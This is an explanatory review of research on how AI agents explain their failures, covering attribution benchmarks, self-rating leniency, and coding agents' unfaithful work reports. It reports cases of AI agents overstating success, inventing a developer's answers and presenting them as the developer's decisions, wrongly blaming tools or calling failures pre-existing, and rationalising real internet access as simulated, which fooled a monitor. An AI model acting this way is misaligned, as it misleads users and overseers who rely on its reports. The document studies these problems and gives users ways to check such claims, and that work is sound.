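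The self-criticism did not indicate good judgment either. One model mentioned its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, yet it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence of the six models when it matched the answers without background information.

An apology to a user can be even less informative. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined how models reply when a user disagrees with them. About 33% of the replies contained an explicit apology. Of those, 58.7% still maintained the original claim, compared with 68.1% of the replies without an apology. The share of replies with an apology rose from 22.5% to 42.4% as the user's challenge became stronger. An agent that says "I'm sorry, that was my mistake" may therefore be responding more to the user's tone than to any evidence about the cause of the failure.

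*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) summarizes earlier studies in which systems that accepted responsibility for a fault kept more of their users' trust than systems that shifted the blame. The benefit may depend on the system, since one of those studies found that machine-like agents did better when they blamed the environment.

If users do reward agents for blaming themselves, that self-blame can hide a real problem elsewhere, just as a chief executive's admission of responsibility can. For example, a user whose request left out an essential detail will probably leave it out again if the agent takes the blame.

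### When the true cause is known

Li and colleagues' second test does have correct answers. It uses their search-and-answer cases from FinQA and Spider, where missing evidence counts as an external cause and faulty reasoning as an internal one. A third label covers cases with sufficient evidence and a correct answer.

A small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, produced the answers. Other models then read the records and diagnosed what had happened, either with a single prompt or in two roles, as the executor that had answered and as an observer. The table shows how often their labels were right before any special training. The last row shows the score from giving every case the most common label, which is "internal" for the FinQA test questions and "correct" for the Spider ones.

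| Accuracy | FinQA, single prompt | FinQA, two roles | Spider, single prompt | Spider, two roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 53.1% | 54.9% | 33.8% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49.8% | 52.9% | 47.7% | 55.6% |
| GLM-4.6 | 43.7% | 43.1% | 35.1% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.2% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 35.4% |
| Always the most common label | 42.1% | 42.1% | 65.0% | 65.0% |

The best model on FinQA scored only 13 points higher than this fixed answer, and on Spider every model scored lower. This comparison holds if the scores cover all three labels, as the set-up suggests. If they cover only failures, the models look even worse, because always answering "internal" would then be right 64% of the time on FinQA and 77% on Spider.

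The task is difficult partly because missing evidence is hard to notice. A model that reads three paragraphs of a financial report cannot see a fourth that the search missed, so it has to work out from the question what should be there. QwQ-32B did much worse when a question required three or more pieces of evidence.

But missing evidence cannot explain most of the errors on Spider, where 672 of the 1,034 cases were correct answers based on sufficient evidence. With the single prompt, QwQ-32B mislabeled about 685 cases. Only 362 cases were failures, so at least 320 of its errors must have been on successful attempts, where it found a nonexistent fault. The prompt may have encouraged this by asking the model to diagnose a failure.

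The false-blame rate also cannot be calculated from accuracy alone. A model that always answered "internal" would score 42% on FinQA without ever blaming the search for its own mistake, but it would never report a real search failure. Another model could get the same score by blaming the search too often. Calculating the reporting rate *h* and the false-blame rate *f* requires knowing which labels each model confused, which the overall scores do not show.

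Models again answered differently in the two roles, blaming the search when acting as executor and the reasoning when acting as observer in 14% to 25% of FinQA cases and 10% to 24% of Spider cases. These figures are poor evidence of a natural bias, because the prompts asked for a defensive executor and a critical observer, and a model that gave defensive answers was partly following instructions.

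Many of the changes also went in other directions. GLM-4.6 answered differently in the two roles for 52.7% of the FinQA cases, but fewer than half of those changes fitted the expected pattern. This looks more like unstable judgment than a consistent tendency for the model to protect itself.

Asking for a second opinion in another role did not reliably improve the diagnosis. It helped Qwen3-30B-A3B on Spider but made little difference elsewhere. In a small simulation of sales negotiations, a seller agent earned a total of $157 without reflection, $164 when it reflected on its own performance, and $135 when an actor and a reviewer debated who was responsible.

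The models in the accuracy test are also small or fairly old, and Li and colleagues did not report these scores for GPT-5.1. A stronger model would probably be better at working out what evidence a question needs, but how much better is unknown.

### Sharing credit and blame with a partner

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026), models explained outcomes they had helped to cause. Pairs of agents played a game that 764 people had played in an earlier experiment, so the agents can be compared directly with humans.

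The players look for food at nine locations in a line, with a predator at the far end. Location 1 is worth 1 point, location 2 is worth 4, and so on up to 81. The risk of attack also rises along the line, but players have to learn it from experience. After 120 rounds alone, each player has 60 rounds with a partner. Each privately chooses a location, and the game puts both at the midpoint, rounded up. They gain or lose the same number of points.

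After a reward, each player rates how much of the credit they deserve, from 0 (all the partner's) to 1 (all their own). After an attack, they do the same for blame. The partner never sees these ratings, so players have less reason to be modest or polite.

People claimed more credit than blame by an average of 0.081, and agents by 0.031. Both differences are small on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents' answers also varied less, and when Okada and colleagues divided each average difference by its spread, the results were almost the same, at 0.48 for people and 0.43 for agents. Whether agents show less bias than people therefore depends on whether the measure adjusts for spread.

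The average is small partly because agents chose an equal split in 74% of rounds. In the other rounds, their answers depended on who had made the riskier choice. They never claimed full responsibility.

| Average share given to oneself | People: credit | People: blame | Agents: credit | Agents: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a safer location than the partner | 47% | 30% | 43% | 43% |
| Chose the same location | 52% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
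| Chose a riskier location | 66% | 62% | 66% | 57% |

Most of the human bias came from the safer partner, who accepted much less blame than credit. Someone who chose location 3 while their partner chose 7 kept the pair further from the predator, so they can reasonably claim some credit when the pair escapes and blame the partner's choice when it does not.

The agents' bias was smaller on average, but it came mainly from the riskier partner, where it is harder to justify. That partner pulled the pair toward the predator, so it should probably accept at least as much blame for an attack as credit for a reward. This is a judgment about fairness, because the game has no correct division of blame.

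The instructions may have contributed to this. Okada and colleagues gave each agent a short description of its attitude to risk so that the agents would differ. Half were told that they generally see risk-taking as worthwhile and feel able to handle it. An agent that follows this description has a reason to see a reward as proof of good judgment and an attack as bad luck.

The scale also required an agent to divide the blame between itself and its partner. Attacks were random, but an agent could not blame bad luck or the predator. In Coutts and colleagues' experiments, people judged a human teammate differently from a random factor, so results about a partner may not carry over to a broken tool or a faulty test.

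All 800 agents were also the same model, Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta released in 2024, and each had one of three descriptions. Running one model 800 times gives a precise estimate for that model, but does not show how newer models or models from other companies would answer.

Human players who gave more weight to their partner's preferences showed less bias in dividing credit and blame. Among the agents this link was weak, and it disappeared when the analysis controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were. An agent's statements about responsibility did little to predict how it would act, and the researchers warn against relying on such statements for oversight.

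### Judging other people's failures

Models also differ from people when they judge failures they had no part in. In *Actual or counterfactual?*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues asked ten models to assign credit and blame to two contestants who try to lift a heavy box together. The researchers gave the models each contestant's strength and effort. The force a contestant contributes is their strength multiplied by their effort.

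Suppose one contestant has a strength of 2 and uses all of it, while another has a strength of 10 and uses a fifth of it. Both contribute a force of 2. People tend to consider how hard someone tried and how much more they could have done, so they would probably blame the second contestant more if the lift fails. Most of the models' answers depended on force alone, which would mean blaming both equally. The models were close to people on successes and differed mainly on failures, though larger models differed less.

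This is a weakness in the reasoning needed to identify environment faults. To decide whether a tool was at fault, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened in a competent attempt. The models in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier, so the weakness may be smaller today.

The contestants' figures contained evidence about the cause. *Talent or Luck?* (Raj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) removed nearly all such evidence, so its results show what a model assumes by default. A typical prompt states that a named person failed a programming class, and the model chooses between low effort, low ability, a difficult task and bad luck. For each answer, Raj and colleagues added the probabilities of the two internal causes, effort and ability, and subtracted those of the two external ones. A positive result means that the model gave the internal causes more probability.

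In these experiments, models tended to give internal explanations for success and external ones for failure, but the three main models differed a great deal. Aya-Expanse-8B, the smallest, favored difficulty and luck as explanations for both success and failure. Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B relied most on effort and least on difficulty, though Qwen-32B also used luck to explain failures. When a second person failed in the same scenario, all three models gave more internal explanations for the first person's failure.

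The answers also changed with the person's name, sex, nationality, race and religion, and these changes were the main subject of the study. For example, the models often gave internal reasons for the failures of people described as German or Japanese. If a model's explanation changes because of the person's name, the model is using something other than evidence about the event.

None of these explanations is self-serving, because they are about what happened to people, not to the models themselves. The prompts also contain no true cause, so an external explanation is neither an excuse nor a mistake. But the models do have different starting assumptions, so if "the task was too hard" appears more often in one model's answers than in another's, part of the difference may be a habit unrelated to self-protection.

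### Rating work the model has just done

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying how a model judges its own work. Developers sometimes have an agent review its own actions before they take effect. Khullar and colleagues tested whether such reviews are too lenient, using ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on tasks such as repairing code and handling email.

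In the coding experiment, a model wrote a fix for a real software problem and rated how likely the fix was to be correct, either in the same reply as the code or in the next one. For comparison, the model also rated the same code in a new conversation, where the code appeared in the user's message. The benchmark's tests showed which fixes worked.

When models rated their code in a new conversation, a randomly chosen working repair got a higher rating than a randomly chosen failed one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when they rated the code in their next reply and to 89% when they rated it in the same reply, mostly because ratings rose more for failed repairs than for working ones.

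The effect on other decisions could be large. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code it had written after reading harmful instructions hidden in the project's files. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 after it had sent the document itself. Changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. More room to reason did not consistently help.

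Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference to its ratings, which usually stayed within about half a point out of 10 whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Placing another model's code in the conversation as if the rating model had written it often had little effect either. In the coding tests, models were most lenient when they had actually produced the work, but in some computer-use scenarios they were also lenient towards actions they had not chosen.

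This makes the role experiment harder to interpret. Li and colleagues told models that they had done the work, which is close to the condition that had little effect here, and still found a clear gap. The records in their benchmark are ambiguous, so a slight change in the prompt may be enough to change the answer, or the instructions to act as a reviewer may have mattered more than authorship. In either case, assigning an agent a role is a poor substitute for having it do the work.

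Khullar and colleagues measured how leniently models rate, not whether they blame the environment, because they did not show models a failed test and ask for the cause. But leniency could lead to false blame in the same way as the confident student's belief that she was prepared. Suppose an agent believes that 15% of tests are defective and that a defective test always fails. If it is 90% sure of its code and the test fails, it should put the probability that the test is defective at 0.15 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.85), or about 64%. If it is only 50% sure, the probability is about 26%. An agent that overrates its code will therefore tend to suspect the test even if its reasoning is otherwise sound.

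Whether this happens in practice depends on what the agent does between writing the code and explaining the failure. The agent may read the error message, rerun the code and find the bug, which would correct its first impression. Khullar and colleagues used short tasks with simple prompts and did not test whether the leniency persists in long tasks.

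## What agents say about failure in real work

In most of the experiments above, a researcher told the model that something had gone wrong and asked for the cause. An agent doing real work has to notice a failure before it can explain the cause, and its report may be the only account of the work that the user reads.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' reports of their work with records of what they had done. The reports came from SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. Yang and colleagues call a claim unfaithful if the records contradict it or if it goes beyond what they support. An unfaithful claim can therefore be true, as when an agent presents a lucky guess about a bug as an established fact.

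They took one report from each of several hundred randomly chosen sessions and kept the 435 that described work. Of these, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. They also built an automatic detector. Its published accuracy implies that about 480 of the 2,356 claims they tested it on, or roughly one in five, were unfaithful.

### Claiming success instead of explaining failure

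To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of cases in which a user challenged the agent's report and the agent then admitted that the report was wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 of the disputed claims.

| Kind of claim | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | The agent reports "Done" after sending its work to the wrong place |
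| Misreported observation | 45 | 13.3% | The agent reports 14 pending to-do items when there are 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 42 | 12.4% | The agent blames a component for a silent app without isolating it |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | The agent reports that a fix is running, but the evidence concerns the old version |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category.

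Most of these reports do not mention a failure, so they do not blame anything for one. In one case, a developer's program failed because its database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist when the program needed them. The agent looked again only after the developer restarted the program and saw the same errors. It then found that its code discarded every database command because each one began with a comment.

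Counting excuses therefore misses most of the problem, as it did with the shareholder letters that gave no cause for bad news. Yang and colleagues included a case only if the agent conceded the point, so their sample also leaves out any agent that answered a complaint by blaming the user's browser and never backed down.

Users also have to notice a false report before they can challenge it. A developer who restarts a program that an agent wrongly said it had fixed soon finds out that it still does not work, but checking whether a server was slow the day before takes more effort. False blame therefore probably goes unchallenged more often than false claims of success.

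Developers needed a median of three further messages to correct a report, though some cases took many more. Yang and colleagues classed about 40% of the developers' messages in these cases as dissatisfied, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction may have been with the broken software rather than the report.

A stricter standard gives a much lower rate of misreporting. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research group Transluce used a language model to look for reports that made the work look better than it was. It found severe cases, meaning blatant conduct by the agent or serious consequences, in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. The two results are compatible, and a developer can expect to see unsupported claims often but very serious ones rarely.

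*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of problems. It analyzes 20,574 sessions, including many from SWE-chat, and identifies 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported what it had done. That share grew over time, but the overall rate of such episodes fell, so the increase does not show that agents misreport their work more often than they used to. Claude models produced about 95% of the annotated responses in SWE-chat, and agents from other companies may behave differently.

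### Explanations that blame a tool

Of the 42 faulty technical explanations, 25 stated a cause that the agent's evidence had not established, and 17 were wrong about how a tool or code works. Yang and colleagues do not count how many of the 42 blamed something outside the agent, but both examples they describe in detail did.

In one case, an app played no sound. A delegated assessment suggested that an audio function might not be receiving any sound from the rest of the program. Without gathering more evidence, the agent stated as fact in its final report that the function produces a stream with no audio in it. The suspicion was reasonable, but nobody had tested the function on its own, so the fault could also have been in the code that prepared the sound.

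In the other example, the software tool Fractor's usual completion message was missing. The agent said that Fractor does not print the message in dry-run mode, which previews changes without making them. The user then showed dry-run output that contained the message. The agent was wrong about the tool, but the real reason for the missing message remained unknown, so it is unclear whether the agent had caused the problem.

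Even if all 42 explanations blamed something external, they would make up only about an eighth of the claims. Yang and colleagues counted claims that agents later took back, not failures, so this share is not the false-blame rate *f*.

Agents could sometimes fairly blame their instructions. Tang and colleagues found that the agent had misread the developer's intent in 26.95% of the episodes they studied. In 44.10% of those cases, the developer had left an important gap in the request. For example, a developer who wants numbered pages might ask for "pagination" and get a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls.

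Multiplying the two figures suggests that an unclear request and a misreading of it occurred together in about 12% of all episodes. This is a rough estimate, because the language model that labeled the causes agreed with human experts only 72% of the time. In some of these cases, a competent agent could have asked what the developer meant.

No study appears to have sampled statements in which agents blame their environment and checked each one, so it is not known how often that blame is correct in real work. The closest substitute is *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which checked what agents believed about their tasks while they worked.

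Researchers examined 400 attempts at SWE-bench Pro problems by four models whose full reasoning is public. A language model picked out every checkable claim about the task, an average of 191 per attempt. An agent then compared each claim with the original code, the task description and the documentation.

At least 9.6% of the claims were false. The models' claims about what the task required were false less often (5.5%) than their claims about how the existing code worked (13.5%). One agent's solution failed because it was based on the false claim that the code already handled every numbered email field, when it handled only the first two.

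Wang and colleagues left out claims about test results and the agent's own changes, so they did not check statements such as "the test is broken." They studied the agent's reasoning, which may differ from what it tells its user. But their results show how an agent could sincerely name the wrong cause of a failure. They traced two-thirds of 188 incorrect solutions to false claims. When they corrected such a claim just before the agent submitted its work, the agent fixed the related defect in 89.0% of cases.

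An agent that misunderstands the existing code cannot name that misunderstanding as the cause of a failure until it recognizes the mistake. Until then it has to look for another cause, and a test that rejects seemingly correct code is an obvious candidate. But false claims about the code are a poor sign of failure by themselves, because 96.7% of the successful attempts contained at least one.

### Test failures that were "already there"

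After changing a program, a coding agent usually runs the project's tests. If some fail, it may report that the failures were pre-existing or unrelated to its changes. This is a way of blaming the environment, since it implies that the code or the tests were already broken.

According to *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, agents often gave this reason for leaving out tests but seldom checked whether it was true. Most of these cases remained ambiguous. Transluce does not say how many there were.

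Knowledge Space's *Agent Scope Evasion* describes a filter that searched an agent's messages for several kinds of unwanted phrases. It found 173 matches in 17 days, of which 73 were phrases such as "not caused by my changes" and "existing issue." Knowledge Space labels these "ownership dodging," which implies that they were excuses, but matching wording doesn't show whether the agent was right. This is also a second-hand account of one log, so it shows little more than that such phrases can be common.

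In an example from *ANTE* (2026), the agent supports the claim better. It notes that 13 tests fail even without its change, all because an online service is unavailable, and concludes that its change introduced no new failures. That conclusion is sound if the same 13 tests, and no others, fail with the change.

An agent can mislead even when it truthfully calls a failure pre-existing, because it may have caused that failure in an earlier session. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) follows agents through a series of changes to a project, with each change building on the agent's own earlier work. Two-thirds of the resulting repositories already had failing tests when the next task began. In 28% of these cases, the agent had produced no valid change in the previous task.

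The agents almost never repaired the failures they inherited, and those unrepaired failures also made the next task harder. Earlier agent work that had passed its tests was as good a starting point as the human developers' code.

An agent that starts a new session without a record of the last one could sincerely call these failures pre-existing. They did exist before the current task, but the user would be wrong to conclude that a human developer or a faulty test had caused them. If agents treat the failures as somebody else's problem in every new session, nobody fixes them.

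### The AI Village's 26 bugs

Agents can also persuade one another that the environment is at fault. This happened in AI Village, a long-running public experiment in which agents from several companies operate computers and work toward goals together. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, by Kozobarich and Horwitz, two regular observers with no connection to the project, gives the fullest account.

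Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reportedly led the other agents in a week-long effort to document 26 supposed bugs. The project's director then told the agents that their problems were mainly user error. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted this and wrote in its memory that the failures it had cataloged came from its own mistakes, but it later went back to reporting bugs.

One of its reports shows how such a bug can arise. Gemini 2.5 Pro began to refer to a nonexistent chat icon on the toolbar. When it tried to click the icon, the calculator opened, and this became the "chat-to-calculator bug."

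Other agents came to share its view of the environment. According to Kozobarich and Horwitz, the Claude models were usually more stable, but they gradually adopted the bug reports and stopped attempting some tasks they could do. Each agent that accepted a report seemed to add evidence for it.

Agreement between agents is strong evidence only if they checked separately. In the earlier example with a base rate of 15.3%, one complaint had a 33% chance of being right. If three agents try the same button and each independently concludes that it is broken, the chance rises to 77%. But if two of them only repeat the first agent's complaint, it stays at 33%. Even separate attempts are weaker evidence than this calculation suggests if the agents tend to misclick in the same way.

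On another occasion, the director said that Gemini models were especially likely to mistake their own errors for bugs. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, sensibly asked for a human volunteer to try to reproduce the bugs, and they did not reappear. But it then recorded in its memory that it had disproved the bugs through its own testing, and left out the director's intervention.

Some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's computer problems were real. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* mentions that staff once repaired its computer. The article is mainly about a later period, when the agent believed that an adversary was working against it through the system. The other agents talked it out of this belief in nine minutes, and the correction was still in its memory a week later. It then began to describe its difficulties as bugs again, although AI Village attributed most of them to misclicks.

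AI Digest's profile of the agent, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, covers its more recent work. The agent had real problems with typing and browsing, and at times its command line was broken and its screen went black, but it tended to blame a tool before checking it. It reported that search and filter functions were "completely broken," then admitted that its testing had been flawed. Twice it misread a list and thought that all its code repositories had disappeared.

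These accounts need some caution. Kozobarich and Horwitz say that theirs is not a rigorous study. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the story in the AI Digest profile, which carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. None of the accounts lists the 26 bugs with a verdict on each, so we can't calculate how often the blame was correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also an older model, and the observers wrote about it because its behavior was unusual.

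### Mistakes that an agent cannot see

Gemini 2.5 Pro may have made an honest mistake. An agent that operates a computer by sight chooses where to click from one screenshot and sees the result in the next. If the click lands just outside a button, nothing happens, and the two screenshots look the same as they would if the button were broken.

When a click has no effect, the probability that the button is broken depends on how often the agent misses. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of buttons are broken. An agent that thinks it misses 1% of the time will put that probability at 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01), or about 67%. If it actually misses 20% of the time, the correct figure is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2), or about 9%. The agent's error resembles that of the whack-a-mole players, who mistook poor hits for good ones.

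Trying again may not help. If the agent misjudges the button's position the same way each time, it will keep missing, and the repeated failures will seem to confirm that the button is broken.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *An agent's account of its own work is not evidence of what*, describes an agent that was asked to log in to a website and missed the effect of its own click. The agent entered a username and password, clicked the login button, and correctly took a "Logout" link as a sign of success. Then it clicked that link, which logged it out. In its final report, the agent said that the presence of a "Login" link showed the login had worked.

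In this case, the unnoticed click led to a false claim of success, but it could easily have led the agent to wrongly blame the website instead. If the agent had recognized the login page, it might have reported that the website kept logging it out.

This innocent explanation fits Gemini 2.5 Pro's early reports better than its later ones. After the director's correction, the agent had a specific reason to suspect its own clicking, but it kept blaming the software. It may have lost track of the correction over a long project, or, like the overconfident salesperson, it may have given too little weight to evidence about its own ability.

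Kozobarich and Horwitz also considered whether the agent knew it was misclicking. The reasoning shown in the Village sometimes treated problems as simple misclicks, while the agent's messages kept calling them bugs. If that reasoning was the agent's own, this would suggest that it reported bugs while believing it had misclicked. However, they suspect that a smaller model summarizes the reasoning before anyone sees it, so the remarks about misclicks may have come from the summarizer.

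Even a model's reasoning may be a poor guide to what it believes. Anthropic investigated several incidents in which a configuration error gave its models internet access during security tests, although their instructions said they had none. The models often wrote in their reasoning that the internet they could reach was a simulation, and Anthropic reported in July 2026 that they appeared to believe this.

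After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased, and that the models had tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that the internet was real in ways that justified continuing with the task. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model said.

Part of the evidence came from showing the results of tool calls to separate copies of one of the models, without the rest of the task. The copies were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system. This resembles Khullar and colleagues' finding that models judge their code more accurately in a new conversation than in the one where they wrote it. Anthropic did not find a single cause of the bias in its training, but the bias was generally less common in its newer models.

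These incidents are only indirect evidence about false blame, because the models were not explaining a failure. They do show that a statement in a model's reasoning can mislead a reader. When Anthropic tested an automated monitor on one of the incidents, the monitor accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. Likewise, a user who reads "the server must be down" in an agent's reasoning still needs evidence about the server.

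### Faults that agents do not report

Agents also fail to mention real faults. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a session in which an agent had to ask a developer questions about a project and record the answers. The tool for asking questions was broken. The agent called it 16 times, and each time it returned a message saying the user had answered, but the message contained no answer.

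The agent never mentioned this. After each empty reply, it invented a choice, wrote it into a file for other agents to follow, and presented it to the developer as the developer's own decision. The agent admitted that it had made up the answers only after the developer, who had seen no questions, asked where they had come from.

The agent would have been right to blame the tool here, and doing so would have saved the developer from having to find the problem. The fault was easier to miss than a crash because the tool seemed to report success. But the agent had enough evidence to notice it, since an empty reply gives no basis for choosing one option over another.

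Transluce found that omissions were harder to detect than false statements, because a judge has to check the whole transcript to establish that the agent left something out. This makes it hard to say how common such cases are and to measure the reporting rate *h*.

Some faults are almost impossible for an agent to report. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code, its coding agent, to clear the model's older reasoning when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. This should have happened once per session, but a bug made it happen on every turn until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

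The bug made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive, so users had good reason to blame the model. The model probably had no way to detect that the software had removed anything. If a user had asked why it kept repeating itself, it might well have apologized for a fault that lay in the surrounding software.

Problems with instructions can also go unreported. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents small programming tasks and a page of general rules. Two of the rules turned out to conflict on these tasks. One required the agents to do exactly what the task specified. The other required them to add idempotency keys, which the tasks did not call for. These keys let a program recognize a repeated request so that it does not, for example, charge a customer twice.

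Three of the agents followed the task. The fourth, OpenAI's Codex CLI, followed the rule about keys, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the page of rules to 67.7% with it. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, although it passed fewer than half of the hidden tests on those steps. The tests it had added did pass, so these reports were not simply false. But a user reading one would have had little reason to suspect that the rules conflicted.

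It is debatable whether this conflict was an environment fault. Three agents did well despite it, so it did not make a competent attempt fail. But Dhuri had not planned the conflict, and the hidden tests follow his own reading of the rule. The 11 steps come from only four projects, in which later steps built on earlier ones, so Codex CLI may have made the underlying decision only a few times.

Even so, a user in this situation would benefit from knowing that two rules conflicted and which one the agent had followed.

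## How to check a claim that the environment was to blame

A user who doubts an agent's explanation of a failure can usually test it. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort, and most claims need only a few of them. Yang and colleagues recommend checking most carefully the claims that determine what someone accepts, merges or deploys. Spending an hour to find the cause of a timeout is probably worthwhile if it blocks a release every week, but may not be if it happened once and a second run worked.

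| Step | Most useful for claims about | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Restate the claim so that it could be false | Anything | A few minutes |
| 2. Find the log entry that supports it | Tools | Minutes, if full logs exist |
| 3. Repeat the failing step | Tools and flaky tests | A few extra calls |
| 4. Run the tests on the earlier code | Tests | A few test runs on a clean copy |
| 5. Run a known correct solution | Tests and set-up | Little if a solution exists, a lot if someone has to write one |
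| 6. Repair the alleged defect and let the agent try again | Tools and tests | The repair and dozens of runs |
| 7. Ask a reader who did not do the work | Instructions, and cases that remain unclear | Up to half an hour per reader |

### Restate the claim so that it could be false

"The environment was unstable" is too vague to test because it fits almost anything that could have happened. A testable version specifies the component, the time, and what went wrong. In the timeout case, it might be "between 14:02 and 14:03, the server was so busy that a program that normally takes 20 seconds took more than 60." A record showing that the server was idle during that minute would refute this.

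Claims about tests and instructions need different wording. The claim might be that a test rejects correct solutions because it requires a function name that doesn't appear in the task, or that competent readers would disagree about what an instruction means.

Restating a claim in more detail rules out only complaints with no checkable content, and it can make a weak claim look stronger. An agent asked for details may supply a time and a component that it never observed, so the new details need evidence too.

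### Find the log entry that supports it

The best evidence is a record that the agent did not write, such as the server's log of its load. If the agent says it failed at 14:02 because the server was overloaded, but the log shows the server was idle then, the claim is false.

An agent's summary of a log is less reliable than the log itself, so a user should read the full output. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to a summary line, which showed 236 files checked and no fixes applied. The agent reported "All clean," but a later check found a formatting error.

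The agent may be at fault even when its log is full of tool errors. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe how a plausible but wrong argument in a tool call can set off a series of error messages and failed retries. They call this downstream contamination, because the consequences are easier to see than the mistake that caused them. It helps to find the first error and inspect the call just before it.

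A missing log entry refutes the claim only if the system would have recorded the fault. *CARE* labels a conversation "inconclusive" when the verdict depends on unavailable runtime evidence. The same label is right for a complaint about a server that nobody was monitoring.

### Repeat the failing step

If the same call fails again, the problem is probably lasting, but either the tool or the agent could still be at fault, because a badly formed request will fail every time. The user can also try a simple request that has worked before. If that fails too, the likely cause is the tool or something it depends on. If it works, the agent's request is the more likely cause, though some tool bugs appear only with certain requests.

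A tool that works when the call is repeated may still have failed the first time, because the server may have recovered since. Repeats can also miss random faults. If a tool fails on 20% of calls, five repeats will all succeed about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

Repeating a step exactly is hard, even from a saved state. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random, then restored five copies of each state and continued each one. The copies agreed with each other in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

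The saved states left out the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers, so all five copies drew the same wrong numbers. Restoring that position removed the differences from the original run. Reruns may therefore agree with each other without reproducing the original. The differences never changed the final grade in this experiment, but the program doing the task followed a fixed plan and retried failed calls, and an agent might react differently.

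### Run the tests on the earlier code

When an agent says that test failures existed before its change, the user can run the same tests on a clean copy of the earlier code. If the same tests fail with the same messages, the change probably did not introduce the failures. If they pass, the change is the most likely cause. Running the tests a few times on each version helps rule out a flaky test.

This check doesn't help with tests of a newly requested feature, because those tests should fail until the feature is built. The agent may also have edited the tests or changed software outside the project, so the comparison needs to use the original tests on a fresh machine.

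The earlier code may contain mistakes the agent made in previous sessions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents fix several bugs in the same project. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from a correct version of the project, but only 36.5% when they started from their own earlier work. To check whether the agent caused a failure in any session, the user needs the code as it was before the agent's first session.

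### Run a known correct solution

If a solution known to be correct fails, the environment has a fault, although the agent's work may also be wrong. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a system that validates its tests and reference solutions this way before trying to explain why an agent failed.

Another useful check is to submit an attempt that does nothing. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested agents in a simulated back office of an online shop. Before running any agents, they checked 720 versions of the tasks. A program given the expected result passed every time, and one that did nothing failed every time. Passing the correct solution isn't enough to show that a test works, because a test that passes everything would pass it too.

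A passing solution shows that the task is possible, but the test may still reject other correct answers. For example, one SWE-bench Verified test required the name `get_annotation`, which the instructions didn't mention. That test would have accepted the original programmer's code. A better check is to have someone who has read only the instructions write a second solution, then run the test on it.

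In everyday work there is often no correct solution to test the environment with, because finding one is the task. A simpler program with known behavior can sometimes be used instead. If a program that normally takes 20 seconds on the server now takes 70, the server is slow, even if the agent's code also has problems.

### Repair the alleged defect and let the agent try again

The earlier checks can establish that a defect exists. To find out how much it contributed to the agent's failures, someone has to remove it and run the agent again.

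Suppose an agent says it keeps failing a research task because a search tool leaves out some results. To check this, the user runs the agent 20 times with the original tool and 20 times with a repaired version.

| | Passed | Failed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| After the repair | 13 | 7 | 65% |

The repair accounts for the difference of 55 percentage points. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 25 to 73 points (by Newcombe's method). The repair almost certainly helped, but the size of its effect is very uncertain. Narrowing the interval to about 10 points on either side would take roughly 120 runs in each environment.

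The agent still failed 7 of 20 runs after the repair, so the search tool was not the only problem. The agent may have made mistakes, or the environment may have a second defect. Running a known correct solution could help find such a defect.

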